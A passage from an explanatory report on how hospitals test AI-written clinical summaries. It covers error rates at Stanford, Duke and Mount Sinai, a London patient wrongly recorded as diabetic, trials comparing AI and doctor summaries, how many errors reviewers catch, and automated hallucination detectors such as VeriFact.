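Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 ahead of the launch of a similar tool from its record supplier. The pilot's results do not apply to the new tool, which has a different design and probably a different model. Hospitals have evaluated such built-in tools separately, for example in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025).

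After a hospital deploys a tool, feedback becomes even scarcer. About 5% of ChatEHR's users give feedback, and two-thirds of it is positive. Gao, Balu and colleagues report in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* that users at Duke rated 4.2% of Scout's answers during its first months, and 62% of the ratings were four or five out of five. A hospital can use such feedback to find problems worth investigating, but a small number of complaints is not evidence that the tool is accurate.

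### Claims that automated checks flagged

An automated check, which does not depend on who volunteers, splits a summary into separate claims, such as one drug with its dose, and uses a language model to compare each claim with the record. At Mount Sinai, Bodanki and colleagues ran such a check on 671 summaries containing 40,452 claims. It flagged 11.79% of the claims as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

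The detector flags a statement when one language model finds no support for what another wrote, and the checking model can also be wrong. The flags therefore cannot establish Yesil Science's claim that the tool "fabricated" nearly one in eight clinical facts.

Bodanki and colleagues developed the detector on 30 summaries and then tested it on five others, which contained 295 claims that doctors also judged. The detector agreed with the doctors on all but nine of these claims (96.95%). High agreement is weak evidence that the detector catches errors, because if 12% of the claims were wrong, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with the doctors on 88%.

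A similar check at Duke shows that a model can agree with human reviewers on most claims and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check Scout's answers to 70 test tasks, and it flagged 51 claims, or 0.73 per answer. They then checked every claim in five of the answers by hand. The model had flagged 17 of these 187 claims, but 11 of the 17 had support in the patient's chart.

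| | Duke | Mount Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked by people | 5 | 5 |
| Claims in them | 187 | 295 |
| Agreement between detector and people | 94% | 97% |
| Claims flagged | 17 | About 35, if the overall rate applies |
| Flags that were wrong | 11 | At most 9 |

At Duke, agreement was 94%, but about two-thirds of the checking model's flags were wrong. In some cases, it missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited. In others, it flagged a reasonable rewording as an error, or flagged an answer for lacking information that nobody had asked for.

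Mount Sinai's detector probably did better. The true rate was around 8.7% of claims if all nine disagreements were false alarms, which would make about a quarter of the detector's flags wrong, and around 14.8% if all nine were errors it missed. These limits hold only if the five test summaries were typical of the other 671. Five is too few to be confident of that, especially since one unusual patient could account for most of the disagreements. Even the lower figure would mean about five unsupported claims per summary.

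Of the six flags that people upheld at Duke, two were for claims that were correct but lacked a proper citation. The other four were for claims that used outdated information that newer notes contradicted, or that put symptoms in the wrong category. Yeh and colleagues write that the review "found no fabricated content", which is accurate, but a reader could miss that the five answers still had four distorted entries between them.

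Distorted entries also seem to be the main problem at Stanford. Shah and colleagues ran an automated check on 719 ChatEHR summaries from the first three months after the tool's launch in September 2025. The check flagged an average of 0.73 hallucinations per summary, which had no basis in the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half of the summaries had two or more flagged claims. The averages from the July 2025 pilot were similar, at 0.74 and 1.75.

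Shah and colleagues read the flagged claims from the pilot and found mostly mistakes about the order of events, laboratory values or vital signs, and who had done what. The model also misstated the overall purpose of care, for example by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

The rates from the three hospitals (seven flagged claims per summary at Mount Sinai, 2.3 at Stanford and 0.7 at Duke) should not be ranked, because they come from different detectors and the summaries differed in length and purpose. Stanford's rate would fall to about 0.8 if false alarms were as common there as at Duke, but there is no particular reason to assume this.

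None of the three checks counts omissions, because each covers only the claims in the summary. A summary with three correct sentences about a patient with 20 problems would get a perfect score. This gap is serious at Mount Sinai, where the tool skipped about 94% of the notes.

### Different summaries of the same record

Bodanki and colleagues also checked whether a summary changed when the tool wrote it again. Of 385 pairs of summaries, 32.7% had identical text and 37.9% had the same meaning. In more than six out of ten pairs, the second summary gave a doctor different information from the first.

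About 126 pairs matched word for word. Assuming these were counted among the pairs with the same meaning, as they should be, only 20 more matched in meaning, and the remaining 239 differed in content. So when the wording differed, the content also differed in 92% of cases.

The usual cause of differences between runs is random sampling, which Murin turned off but suppliers often leave on. A different word early in the summary can lead the model to mention a different problem or leave one out. Some of the differences at Mount Sinai could be legitimate if staff added notes between the two runs.

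Requiring two summaries to have the same meaning is a demanding standard when each contains 60 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.6% chance of changing, only 38% of pairs would match completely. Many of the differences may therefore have been small, such as an extra test result in one version. But a small difference can still matter. If only one version lists a blood thinner among the current drugs, then either that version is wrong or the other left out a drug the patient takes.

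Unstable output also weakens every other kind of test. A reviewer who finds a summary correct has checked only that version, and the doctor on the next shift may get another. Two doctors discussing a patient by phone may be looking at different summaries without knowing it. A hospital can avoid this mismatch by storing one version for everybody until the record changes, though everybody would then see the same errors.

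Mount Sinai also surveyed the clinicians. Almost all (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as a sign of scepticism, but it could just as well be a cause for concern, since the summaries had several flagged claims each.

Shah and colleagues expect users to check AI-written text less as they get used to it. They recommend that hospitals monitor both the quality of the output and how often users open the source documents. Monitoring how often users open the sources seems sensible and easy, since the record system already logs which documents people open.

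### Faults found during testing

Staff at Duke found faults in Scout as it grew from a few hundred users to 2,635.

In April 2026, clinicians testing a task that wrote discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misunderstood doses described in words and added them up incorrectly. For example, if a note said that a doctor had raised a dose from 25 mg to 50 mg, the model could report 75 mg. Yeh and colleagues write that the results looked plausible and that only reviewers who knew how clinicians write about doses could spot the mistake. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, and later added the same rule to the instructions for every Scout task. No affected summary had entered a patient's chart.

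A language model used as a checker might have missed this, since all the numbers in the calculation appear in the notes. The rule is also useful for designing a schema. A dose field that takes the original wording is harder for software to process than a numeric one, but it gives the model less opportunity to change the dose.

The other fault was in the software around the model. Scout uses a separate component to search the record, and the main model writes its answer from what that component finds. During testing in May 2026, staff found that the search could fail after it had begun to return evidence. Scout checked for evidence only once, after the search had finished, so it could in principle have written an answer with no evidence to support it. Duke moved the check to just before the model writes its answer and now tests for this failure before releasing each new version.

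Most summary tools that search a record before writing could have a fault like this. If the model receives no notes, it may invent a summary, much as GPT-5.2 did with the empty invoice. The hospital might never notice, because the failure is rare and the output looks normal.

Both discoveries came from deliberate testing. Yeh and colleagues analysed 80,465 tasks over 11 months to study who used Scout and for what, but they did not reassess the accuracy of its answers. The large number of tasks shows that clinicians wanted the tool, but the earlier trial and its small manual review remain the main evidence about its errors.

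Duke logs every task with its answer and citations. If staff discover a fault, they can identify and warn the users who received affected answers. This is a considerable advantage over a tool that displays a summary without saving a copy.

It also requires more evidence as more people use a prompt. A clinician who saves a prompt for personal use has to check each answer. To share the prompt with up to about five people, a team must test it on at least five patients and achieve a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Wider use requires at least 30 test runs, and prompts approved for the whole health system undergo continuing automated checks. By August 2026, clinicians had saved 752 prompts, two of which had completed the final stage.

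Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds. The first threshold is easy to pass by luck. If each patient counts as a success or a failure, a prompt has to succeed on all five, because four out of five is only 80%. A prompt that fails for one patient in five would still pass about a third of the time. That may be acceptable for a small group who know they are running a test, but not for a whole hospital.

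Stanford similarly tests tasks that run automatically against a set of patient records with answers that clinicians have approved, and repeats the test whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the model. Early trials of two tools that the hospital built within the same year show why each task needs its own test. Two-thirds of the summaries prepared before visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but nurses found only one in eight summaries of their shifts usable.

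### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, although he did not have diabetes. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reported the case in *Fortune*, which reviewed his medical records.

The patient happened to have a blood test booked for the next day. The nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his notes together. An entry labelled as generated by "Annie AI", a tool from Anima Health, recorded type 2 diabetes and listed drugs for it with doses. The entry dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and breathlessness from probable angina (pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart), and he had had neither symptom. It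 gave the letter's source as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service, called it a "one-off case of human error". He said the practice uses Anima only to suggest codes and a summary, and that a person has to review every document. The staff member who reviewed this one spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries.

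Both explanations are probably right. The reviewer saved the wrong version, but would have had nothing to correct if the summary had been about the patient's tonsillitis. The published accounts do not establish why it wasn't, and only Anima's logs could. The made-up address looks like sample text, so the model may have received a test document, or no readable document, and written a typical hospital letter. An error in the practice's handling of documents is also possible.

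The case shows that an almost entirely unsupported summary can get into a real patient's record even after a human reviewer has noticed that it is wrong. It also shows that an entry can have effects without anyone rereading it. The invitation presumably went out because the record now listed the patient as diabetic. If he had been taken unconscious to an emergency department, the doctors might have found a false history of heart disease and a list of drugs he had never taken.

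This case doesn't show how often such errors happen, because nobody has published how many summaries Annie had written by then or how many contained errors. The error came to light because the false diagnosis of diabetes produced a letter that a healthy young man could recognise as a mistake. An older patient with several illnesses might have gone to the appointment. If the tool had instead left diabetes out of the record of someone who had it, no letter would have arrived to alert the patient.

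## Trials with doctors: comparison with human summaries, and how many errors reviewers catch

Researchers can compare a model's summaries with ones that doctors wrote, to see whether a busy doctor would have made fewer errors. They can also have a doctor review the model's draft and check which errors remain. Most of these studies cover discharge summaries, which are largely prose. The main exception is Duke's trial, in which people filled in fixed templates.

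### Errors in doctors' own summaries

The most detailed count comes from *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a San Francisco study that compared two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays lasting three to six days. A doctor had written one at the time, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the other from the notes. Fourteen hospital doctors, two for each stay, checked both summaries against the notes without knowing which was which.

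| Errors per summary | Doctors | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1.82 | 2.91 |

The doctors' summaries averaged nearly two errors. Most of the model's extra errors were omissions, and the small difference in hallucinations could be due to chance. A typical error was equally harmful whether the model or a doctor made it, but the model made more errors, so its summaries scored higher for potential harm overall (0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7). Eleven errors, six by the model and five by doctors, could have caused permanent harm, and ten of these were omissions.

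The reviewers nevertheless had no clear preference between the two versions, and found the model's more concise and easier to follow. A study that measures only doctors' preferences could therefore miss a difference of one error per summary.

Some of the "hallucinations" in doctors' summaries are probably true. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) split doctors' discharge summaries into 33,522 facts and looked for each one in the patient's earlier notes. It found no support for 81.2% of them, compared with about 35% of the facts in summaries by two models. Doctors don't invent four-fifths of what they write. The search may have missed some support, and doctors also include follow-up decisions made as the patient leaves, conversations with the family and conclusions that nobody has written down yet. A reviewer who has only the notes will therefore tend to judge a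 doctor's summary too harshly, which favours the model in most of these comparisons.

A comparison at a Dutch academic hospital also found omissions to be the model's main weakness. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones the model had written. The model's summaries were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

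### Two studies that favoured the model

Goldsmith and colleagues at Imperial College London, by contrast, found that doctors were more willing to sign a model's summaries than those written by doctors. They used summaries of 1,294 hospital stays, half written by a doctor at the time and half by GPT-4o mini. Imperial's account omits how they divided the stays. Twelve doctors who routinely write such summaries judged them without knowing which were the model's. They would have signed 92% of the model's summaries with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the doctors'.

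Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that 26.2% of the model's summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the doctors'. For the plan after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. These ratings combine omissions with false statements, so they don't show which of the two the model avoided. The judges also rated the model's summaries higher for clarity and tone. The study was retrospective, though Yesil calls it a trial, and no doctor used the tool while treating a patient.

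Researchers at Stony Brook University in New York State tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on 60 cases, with a focus on long stays. *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) reports that doctors preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 95% of the time. They found fewer clinically relevant omissions in the model's summaries and thought them easier to understand and to use for follow-up care, but saw no significant difference in how likely or how serious any harm would be. Readability probably explains much of this preference, and 60 cases are too few to compare rare, dangerous errors.

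Better models may explain part of the change since the San Francisco study, but not the London result, because GPT-4o mini is a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4 Turbo. The doctors' summaries seem to have been worse in London. Nearly half of them scored 3 or more for potential harm, while those in San Francisco averaged 0.36. The two teams may have used different scales, but the gap is wide. At Imperial, doctors in their first two years after medical school routinely write these summaries. Whether a model does better than doctors therefore depends on which doctors it is compared with, and a hospital has to measure the errors in its own summaries to find out.

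The 92% may also include summaries that needed correction. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test at Imperial that asked doctors about each summary, "would you be willing to sign your name to it?" At first the doctors could answer only yes or no, and they refused 20 of 43. After the team revised the prompt and added the answer "yes, with minor changes", doctors refused 7 of 39. For the final nine test summaries, they answered yes to three and "yes, with minor changes" to five. If the larger study followed a similar pattern, many of the approved summaries had something wrong with them, and a "minor change" could mean correcting a dose.

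The judges would have signed only 70% of the summaries that patients had gone home with, although their colleagues had presumably signed them all. Either doctors apply a stricter standard in a study than on a busy ward, or they disagree a good deal about what is acceptable. Both explanations are reasons to doubt a safeguard that depends on a doctor's signature.

### Summaries after a doctor has edited them

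Hospitals generally intend a doctor to edit the draft, so the finished documents matter more than the drafts. Small and colleagues compared finished documents for 100 admissions of four to eight days at NYU Langone Health in New York. Each admission had one hospital course written by doctors at the time and another generated by an Epic tool that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents edited both versions in random order without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to edit each version. Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions, also blind. Two of them judged each pair.

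The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Small and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the AI drafts were better. The percentage is the number of characters changed divided by the length of the longer version (before or after editing). The AI drafts were longer (282 words versus 226), so the same amount of editing produces a lower percentage. The residents changed 21% fewer characters in the AI drafts, but that difference was not statistically significant.

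The attending physicians rated the edited AI-based versions as more complete than the doctors' versions and about equally concise and cohesive, but were less satisfied with their accuracy. In 129 of 200 comparisons, they saw no difference in false statements. They favoured the doctor's version in 52, though only slightly in 43 of those, and the AI-based version in 19.

The attending physicians rated the summaries only after a doctor had reviewed the AI drafts, so that doctor had either left in or added the errors they found. The Becker's article *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports these errors as inaccuracies in the AI drafts, which makes the result seem less worrying than it is. Small and colleagues call the result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more errors than they do now.

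This evidence is limited. Three minutes is short, and the residents may not have treated the patients whose notes they were editing. Two attending physicians gave exactly the same rating in only 26% to 47% of cases, depending on the question. The older models also couldn't process all the notes at once, so the tool summarised its own summaries and often got the order of events wrong. Newer models don't need that workaround.

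Gao and colleagues' trial of Scout at Duke comes closest to testing structured summaries. Its 20 participants, half of them doctors and the rest nurses and other clinical staff, filled in set templates, such as a form for a meeting about a patient's cancer treatment. Each completed five cases with Scout and five with the record alone, and was randomly assigned which set to do first. They had to verify Scout's answers. A senior doctor in each of seven specialties then graded the forms from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones had been completed with Scout.

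Forms completed with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness, 0.20 higher for accuracy and 0.05 higher for relevance. Only the gain in completeness was clearly larger than chance would explain. With Scout, participants finished in about six minutes instead of nearly ten.

Gao and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to half a point. For accuracy, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.20 to a gain of 0.61, so Scout passed. In their grading scheme, 8 means no clinically significant errors and 7 means an error of moderate relevance. If one form in five dropped from 8 to 7, the average would fall by 0.20, and the results don't quite rule out a loss that large. Each specialty also had only one grader, who had written its cases.

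Even so, this is fairly good evidence that people who use such a tool and check its output can fill in a form more completely than people without it, and about as accurately. It does not show how many of Scout's errors the participants corrected.

### How many errors doctors catch

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports the share of errors that reviewers caught in a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomised 153 children to discharge documents that staff assembled from a standard template or to drafts by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts, and compared the drafts with the final versions.

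Doctors removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). With so few errors, the true rates could be about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations, assuming the errors were independent. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real.

Doctors are plausibly more likely to notice an invented entry than a distorted one. A doctor who has just examined a child will notice a symptom that nobody mentioned. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary medical term. "MS" in a note can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and a doctor who checks the note will find letters that fit the wrong expansion too.

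These were the model's own errors, which makes them realistic, but the researchers could count only the ones they found. Yesil does not report how many doctors took part or how long they spent on each document.

Biro and colleagues avoided the counting problem in 2025 by giving doctors drafts with known errors. The drafts were replies to patients' messages rather than summaries, and the patients were fictitious. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 primary care doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all of them. Medical Economics reports that everyone else "sent" at least one reply containing an error. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

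Some of the faulty drafts contained factual errors and others harmful omissions. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft, and the average miss rate of 66.6% is also about 13 doctors per draft. All the faulty drafts must therefore have been about equally hard to catch, which suggests that the doctors noticed omissions roughly as often as factual errors.

That may not hold for summaries. Doctors can notice that a reply lacks a warning from medical knowledge alone, but to notice that a medication list lacks a drug, they need to know what the patient takes. None of these studies measured how often doctors catch a false placeholder or a missing list entry in a summary.

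### Is a doctor's review enough?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output and overlook its mistakes, especially when the output is polished. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor a highly reliable system less closely and so miss the few errors it makes.

A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argues that finding the rare bad note from an AI scribe, which drafts notes from recorded visits, is harder than typing notes was. In one pilot, 94.7% of notes had no serious errors. About one note in 19 therefore had a serious error, and a clinician might read a whole day's notes without seeing one. Clinicians signed nearly 15% of the notes without edits.

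The case for relying on review is that the doctor knows the patient, is responsible for the document and can concentrate on what matters. The results give this argument some support. In the children's trial, reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. At Duke, forms that people had checked were as accurate as those they had completed by hand. And if doctors' own summaries contain almost two errors each, as in San Francisco, it is unreasonable to require reviewed AI summaries to have none.

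Doctors who review AI drafts can miss errors that look plausible. In the children's trial, they edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations. The 58 AI-assisted documents contained no serious errors, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. At NYU, the residents edited the AI text less and left more errors in it. A hospital that monitors only how much its doctors edit could therefore conclude that the tool is good when the doctors are not reviewing carefully.

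The argument about complacency can be overstated, though. The number of errors left in a document is

errors in the draft × (1 − share caught)

In the children's trial, the 58 drafts had 44 errors of the two kinds, or 0.76 per document. Doctors caught 24 of them (55%), which left 0.34 per document. If a better model made half as many errors, more would remain than now only if doctors caught fewer than about 9% of them. Doctors would probably not become that complacent, so a more accurate model should still mean fewer errors in the record. But a growing share of the remaining errors may be plausible ones, which doctors catch least often.

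Automation bias does not affect everyone equally. Biro's doctors trusted the drafts and missed most of the errors. Duke's participants felt slightly less sure of their performance when they used Scout, although their forms scored at least as well. One possible reason is that they were told to verify the output and could open the passage behind each statement. NYU Langone added similar links after its study, and Becker's reports that NYU Langone planned a randomised trial of the tool. It is still unclear whether the links help, because neither the Duke nor the NYU Langone study compared a tool with links to the same tool without them, and Stanford's pilot had no comparison summaries.

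Review removes many errors, but how many depends heavily on the kind of error. Reviewers seem to be good at catching false additions that a doctor who knows the patient would recognise. They are poor at catching familiar-looking terms used with the wrong meaning, and how often they catch omissions in summaries is unknown. A hospital should not assume that a doctor's signature makes up for not testing the drafts.

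In Britain, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital has used an AI discharge tool since August 2025, and a national rollout is planned. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs want more evidence of safety before the rollout, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*. The London study doesn't provide that evidence, because it tested a different tool and its judges rated summaries without using them to treat anyone.

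### Patient outcomes

None of these studies measured the effect on patients' health. The children's trial came closest. Its main outcome was how well families' understanding at follow-up matched the record, and the two groups were practically the same (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The harm scores in the other studies are doctors' estimates of what an error might do.

Most errors in a summary never affect the patient, so a trial of health outcomes would have to be much larger than the San Francisco and NYU studies, which had 100 patients each. If better summaries reduced the share of patients who return to hospital within a month from 15% to 14%, researchers would need about 19,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

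## Automated checks for unsupported and missing entries

Doctors who edit drafts miss some errors, so developers are building programs that compare each summary with its notes. A program can check each summary entry against the notes to find unsupported and distorted entries. It can also find omissions by checking whether each important fact in the notes appears in the summary. The table shows what an ideal program would find in the flawed summary of the invented note.

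| Error in the summary | From summary to notes | From notes to summary |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected pneumonia listed as a diagnosis | Found | Found, if the program counts "suspected" as part of the fact |
| Type 2 diabetes missing | Not found | Found |
| Denied chest pain listed as a symptom | Found | Found, because the denial is missing |
| Stopped lisinopril listed as current | Found | Found, because the stop is missing |
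| Potassium "not specified" | Found only if the program also checks placeholders | Found |
| "No known allergies" without a source | Found | Not found |

Unsupported entries are easier for a program to find than missing ones, because a summary is short and every entry in it needs support. To find missing entries, the program has to start from the notes, which may contain thousands of facts, and decide which ones matter, since most do not belong in a summary.

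### From summary to notes: VeriFact

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Stanford that starts from the summary and splits it into sentences or into atomic claims, which each make one checkable statement. The system splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores the resulting facts in a database, with the date and type of note. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts that are close in wording or meaning. A language model compares the claim with these facts and labels it "supported" if the record fully backs it, "not supported" if the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, or "not addressed" if the record does not mention it.

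In one example, a summary stated that doctors had intubated a 77-year-old man because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes recorded that the intubation was for a procedure, and VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported". The same summary mentioned vomiting, which VeriFact could not find in the record and labelled "not addressed". The intubation claim is a distorted entry, and the vomiting is an unsupported one. In the invented summary, VeriFact should label the current lisinopril "not supported" and the statement of no known allergies "not addressed".

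Splitting prose into claims can create errors. When VeriFact's model, Llama 3.1, split a sentence about several tests, one of the resulting claims was that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which such a test cannot show. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that models vary widely at this step. Google's Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. Structured summaries should largely avoid the problem, because an entry is nearly a claim already. The program only has to add the field's name, turning "lisinopril" into "the patient currently takes lisinopril".

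To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients from an older Boston intensive-care database. Each patient had two accounts of the hospital stay, one by a doctor and one by Llama 3.1. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from these accounts. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the majority label became the reference standard. Other doctors settled the cases where all three differed. The table gives the results for the accounts Llama wrote.

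| | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison favors VeriFact, because the first column compares clinicians with each other, and both can be wrong, while the second compares VeriFact with a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes. If two clinicians agree on 88.5% of claims and make their mistakes independently, each is right about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives about 92% for sentences. By that measure, VeriFact is about as good as a clinician at judging sentences and somewhat worse at judging atomic claims.

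High agreement is also easy to reach when most claims are correct, as with Mount Sinai's detector. Clinicians agreed much less about possible errors. Agreement was only 34% for atomic claims that at least one of them had labelled "not supported", so the reference standard is least reliable for possible errors, the claims that matter most. VeriFact also tended to choose "not supported" where the clinicians had chosen "not addressed", and one of its best versions never used "not addressed" for a sentence that Llama had written. Its labels are therefore more reliable for identifying wrong entries than for telling whether those entries are distorted or invented.

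The number of retrieved facts affected accuracy more than any other setting, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts, the most that the team's computers could handle. Searching the whole record also worked better than searching only the current admission. A hospital that limits the search to save money will probably get a less accurate check.

VeriFact did worse on text written by doctors, who know things that are not in the notes. Even with the two negative labels merged, its labels matched the reference standard for only 79% of atomic claims. Chung and colleagues expect a similar decline when doctors edit a model's draft, so it makes sense to run the check before they edit. VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. If a summary repeated the false diabetes diagnosis that the London practice saved, VeriFact would probably label it "supported".

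The team has since tested more models. Their current dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements and includes labels from newer models such as Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best version now agrees with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. None of these versions checks for omissions.

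### Training a model with a detector

Developers can also use a detector to improve the model that writes the summaries. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, did this with a small Llama model that turned accounts of hospital stays into instructions for patients going home. The model wrote a draft, a detector marked unsupported content, and the model revised it. These steps repeated until the detector found nothing more or the program reached a set limit.

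The team then paired each first draft with its revision and trained the model to prefer the revision, a method called direct preference optimization. After training, the model can write without the detector.

Clinicians who did not know which version had written each text counted the hallucinations and sorted them into 11 categories. Nine cover unsupported content: conditions, procedures, medications, times, locations, numbers, names, words and anything else. The other two cover facts that contradict the source and facts that are incorrect. The clinicians found none in the last category.

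| Version of the model | Unsupported conditions, procedures and medications | Other unsupported content | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 11 | 10 | 8 | 29 |
| Trained on doctors' own instructions | 34 | 16 | 7 | 57 |
| Revises its drafts with a detector | 7 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Trained to prefer the revisions | 4 | 3 | 8 | 15 |

Training on the revisions reduced unsupported content from 21 instances to seven but left all eight contradictions. That would be disappointing for structured summaries, where many of the dangerous errors are distorted entries. The lack of improvement on contradictions may be due to chance, because the counts are small and revision with the same detector, without training, left only one contradiction.

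Training on doctors' instructions nearly doubled the hallucinations. A plausible reason is that doctors include facts from outside the notes, as they do in discharge summaries, so the model learns to add details that sound right but have no source. Before training a model on their past summaries, hospitals should check how much of the content has a source in the notes.

Seethakantha and colleagues report average quality ratings that are all consistent with 20 texts, each scored by two raters. If so, the 29 hallucinations with the ordinary prompt come to about one and a half per text. With numbers this small, the fall from 29 to 22 could easily be chance, while the fall to 15 is more convincing. The researchers did not count omissions, and a model can hallucinate less by writing less. The clinicians' relevance ratings rose after training, which is mildly reassuring.

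### Strict and lenient checkers

A detector's error rate depends heavily on its instructions. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and obtained 565 notes, in which a model found 13,678 possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important ones, and a third broke ties. Only 618 remained, but they were spread over 177 notes, or 31.3%.

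For a fifth of the notes, the team then replaced the strict instruction, which told the model to refute a possible error whenever that was defensible, with a lenient one. This change alone raised the share of possible errors that the model upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of these notes judged to contain an error from 28% to 97%. A hospital that uses a detector to compare two versions of its own tool should therefore use the same detector model and prompt for both.

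Clinicians' reviews did not settle which standard is right. A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors that had passed the strict standard, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But both also upheld every rejected error they saw, 13 in total. Either the strict standard discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree that something is wrong when asked to check it.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medications. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In another case, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Both notes should have used a placeholder. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes marked information as unknown.

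Omissions made up 23% of the verified errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. Part of the difference may come from the checking models, which confirmed 32% of the suspected wrong doses and 25% of the suspected fabrications, but only 6% of the suspected omissions.

### Asking a model what is missing

Language models are poor at noticing missing text, even when they have the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to software. A simple program can do this perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an F1 of only 71%. When the team added lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on software changes.

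Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of its input to the others, because a removed line, unlike an added one, leaves nothing to attend to. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But medical notes make the task harder because a note rewords its source and deliberately leaves out much of it.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested the medical version of the task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The lead author is affiliated with Composo, which makes evaluation software, and the paper recommends the team's own method. The team therefore has an interest in showing that ordinary checks fail, but it has published the note pairs, prompts and judges' answers, so others can repeat the test.

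The sources were transcripts of acted or invented consultations rather than hospital records, and the notes were prose without structured fields. The team had first hoped to use clinicians' notes as the reference standard, and audited 98 against the transcripts. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. More than half of the discrepancies in the British notes were missing facts. Some of these omissions were probably reasonable, since a doctor's note does not have to contain everything the patient mentioned. Even so, a study that scores summaries against a doctor's version may count a correct extra fact as an error and overlook a fact missing from both.

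The team had a model list the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and then made copies of the notes with one planted error each. This produced 500 pairs of one clean and one flawed note. The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered fact in the other 202.

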